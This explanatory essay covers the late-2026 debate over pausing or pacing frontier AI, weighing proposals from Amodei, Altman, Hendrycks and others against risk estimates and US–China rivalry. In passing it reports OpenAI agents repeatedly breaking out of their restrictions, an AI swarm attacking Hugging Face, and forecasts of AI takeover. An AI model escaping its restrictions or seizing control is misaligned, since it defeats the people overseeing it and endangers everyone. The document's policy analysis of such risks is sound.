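On 30 November 2026, a user called wolajacy posted *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI. Wolajacy argues for going ahead because never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. In wolajacy's view, AI progress is driven by better chips, which come slowly, and rising investment, which depends on market sentiment. Wolajacy expects a pause to break the momentum, drive investors away and make restarting difficult, so that it "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest.

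How likely would a pause have to be to become permanent for this argument to work? Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and that a short pause would halve it. With Bostrom's figures of 40 years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching now gives people 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. If the pause has a chance q of turning into "never", it gives

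(1 − q) × 0.9 × 1,400 + q × 40.

Going ahead and pausing are equally good when q is about 11%, and going ahead is better when q is higher. Counting deaths during the pause would lower this threshold somewhat. Someone who cares about the whole human future might set it higher. If a future without superintelligence were worth half as much as one with it, q would have to exceed 25% for going ahead to be better.

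An 11% chance isn't absurdly high, but AI has had winters before, in the 1970s and around 1990, and funding came back each time, though it took years. AI companies now also have paying customers, who would still want the existing models during a pause on new ones. A winter of ten or fifteen years seems more plausible to me than a permanent one, but even the shorter one would be a heavy loss for people who are already old.

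Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has a different objection to a pause. He said at a conference in New York in November that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). This seems exaggerated for today's largest training runs. They need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could monitor these chips and buildings without reading anyone's messages.

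Hodak's warning is more convincing for a long ban. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed would halve 15 times in ten years, so a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about three. Enforcing a ban on runs that small would mean watching private individuals. If the ban also covered research, methods would presumably improve more slowly, but the authorities would have to watch researchers.

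### Amodei's and Altman's proposals for pacing

Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it for good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) supports pacing partly because AI's growing ability to help build its successors has, he says, made progress much faster since roughly the summer. He also thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

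He says a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cheating. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom advises a brief pause near the end for similar reasons. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. He also proposed that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

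On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help develop future ones. Finally, he wants the government to slow frontier AI development as a whole, preferably by blocking models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

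Anthropic also announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller experiments continued during the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It promised not to use any new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training.

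Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used the group's model to estimate how much time the measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median delays for the waiting periods, assuming that companies apply them throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
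|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic promised | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposed for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the delay happens once and other research continues, whereas a waiting period would slow every new model. The figures come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, but none is close to the "year or two" that Amodei wants. Giving the government power to block unsafe models might gain much more time, depending on where it set the thresholds and whether it enforced them.

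A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. They think the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They go beyond the usual case for alignment by saying that people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it.

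They propose to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but it is an odd way to compare machines with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted the next piece of text worse than even fairly small language models, so by this measure AI passed humans years ago. Developers also give models many of their most useful and dangerous skills after pretraining, by rewarding them for completing tasks. This training can leave perplexity unchanged or make it worse. OpenAI says it would use perplexity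 alongside other tests. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently.

OpenAI had already stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, after its agents repeatedly broke out of their restrictions. Altman and Brockman say this came "at a real competitive cost", and that they did so without knowing whether their rivals kept to similar standards. That is a good argument for common rules, but they don't say who should enforce them.

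### The case for a pause

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used to favour narrow technical rules. He says the companies blocked them for years, so he now wants "a more blunt intervention". On the same panel as Hodak, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold and voice models. During the pause, companies could keep selling access to existing models, make them more reliable, and help repair weaknesses in power grids and other infrastructure, Constantin reports.

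His proposal combines a pause with much of Aguirre's idea of tools. It weakens the charge that a pause would deprive sick people of AI's help, because many of the near-term benefits would continue. It would postpone the discoveries that only a much more capable general system could make.

The AI Futures Project also wants a pause, but as the first step in a negotiation. Lifland argues that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If China is determined to race regardless, he thinks American companies should resume, as slowly as they can without losing.

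The urgency comes from forecasts that superintelligence may be close. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz himself thinks it is unlikely, but a realistic possibility, that people will lose control in 2027. A pause would be less useful if these forecasts were too early, because researchers would again be studying systems too weak to teach them what they need, which was Amodei's point about 2023.

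US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They want the ban to be permanent, so the argument that a pause might never end doesn't trouble them. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which makes some law more likely. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

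### Rivalry with China

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

A country that slows down alone can gain no more time for safety than the length of its lead. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and Chinese companies maintain their speed. If the Americans stop, the Chinese catch up in nine months. If the Americans continue at half speed, the Chinese need 18 months to catch up, but the Americans do nine months' worth of work in that time, so they still gain only nine months for safety. Amodei's extra year or two is therefore probably out of reach unless China slows down too. Lifland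 emphasizes this weakness in Amodei's case against a pause.

The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, they will slow down when the Americans do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, especially if China had to push the frontier forward itself. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote in January that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that nobody should help it catch up. Export controls on chips could extend the American lead, though they may also make China less willing to negotiate.

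Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems eager to slow down. Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance. That suspicion has some basis, since Amodei defends export controls in the essay that sets out the plan. The two countries did agree in September on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a small start, but it doesn't commit either of them to slow down.

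### What the companies stand to gain

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Albergotti (2025), who reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

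Amodei's proposals would not all favour Anthropic. Audits and evaluators cost a large company less, relative to its size, than a small one. But a waiting period for models with significantly greater abilities would mostly delay whichever company is ahead, which is often Anthropic, and help slower rivals catch up.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives a better reason to doubt the six-week delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. In October the company had already told investors, in its share offering documents, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Two new models went on sale in November as the offering approached. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, since a false statement to investors would be legally dangerous.

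Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. Funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't simply show approval of the delay, but it does suggest that investors didn't think the delay would cost the company much. Amodei wrote in October that a longer delay, holding back the model Mythos from February to June, had probably erased much of Anthropic's lead of several months.

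Embedded evaluators could make such promises easier to check. But Mowshowitz says the companies so far seem not to have given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

Commercial interests also affect what faster AI progress would be used for. Hendrycks said that, apart from Google, the leading laboratories put few people on healthcare because most of their revenue comes from coding. At some of them, he said, the healthcare team is one person or nobody. If that is right, the companies could do more about disease by moving staff to healthcare, without waiting for a more intelligent model.

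### Facts and values

Much of this dispute is over factual questions that nobody can settle yet: how quickly safety research reduces the risk, whether investment would return after a pause, whether China would sign an agreement, and whether inspectors could verify it. Two people with the same values could answer these questions differently and reach opposite conclusions.

Mowshowitz repeats the question of whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, his objection to a pause is mainly that others won't join. Otherwise, he must think the benefits are worth the remaining risk, and no treaty with China would change his mind. Amodei gives both kinds of reason in his essay but doesn't say which is decisive.

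People could also agree on the probabilities and still disagree about what to do. In a discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt, one commenter says the decision depends entirely on the probabilities, because nearly everyone would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1%, and everyone would want to ban the machines if it were 50%. Another replies that 1% of eight billion people is already 80 million, before counting children who would never be born.

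Some people would object to superintelligence even if it were safe. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* quotes Alexandr Wang of Meta, who wrote in November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman said society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, which he called "a very deep question". Both men still want to build very powerful systems. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz says that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad.

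A patient with an incurable disease might not care who runs the world as long as someone finds the cure, while Aguirre would care a great deal, even if the machines governed well. More evidence about AI could help them both estimate how likely a handover to machines is, but it could not settle how much it matters that people remain in charge.
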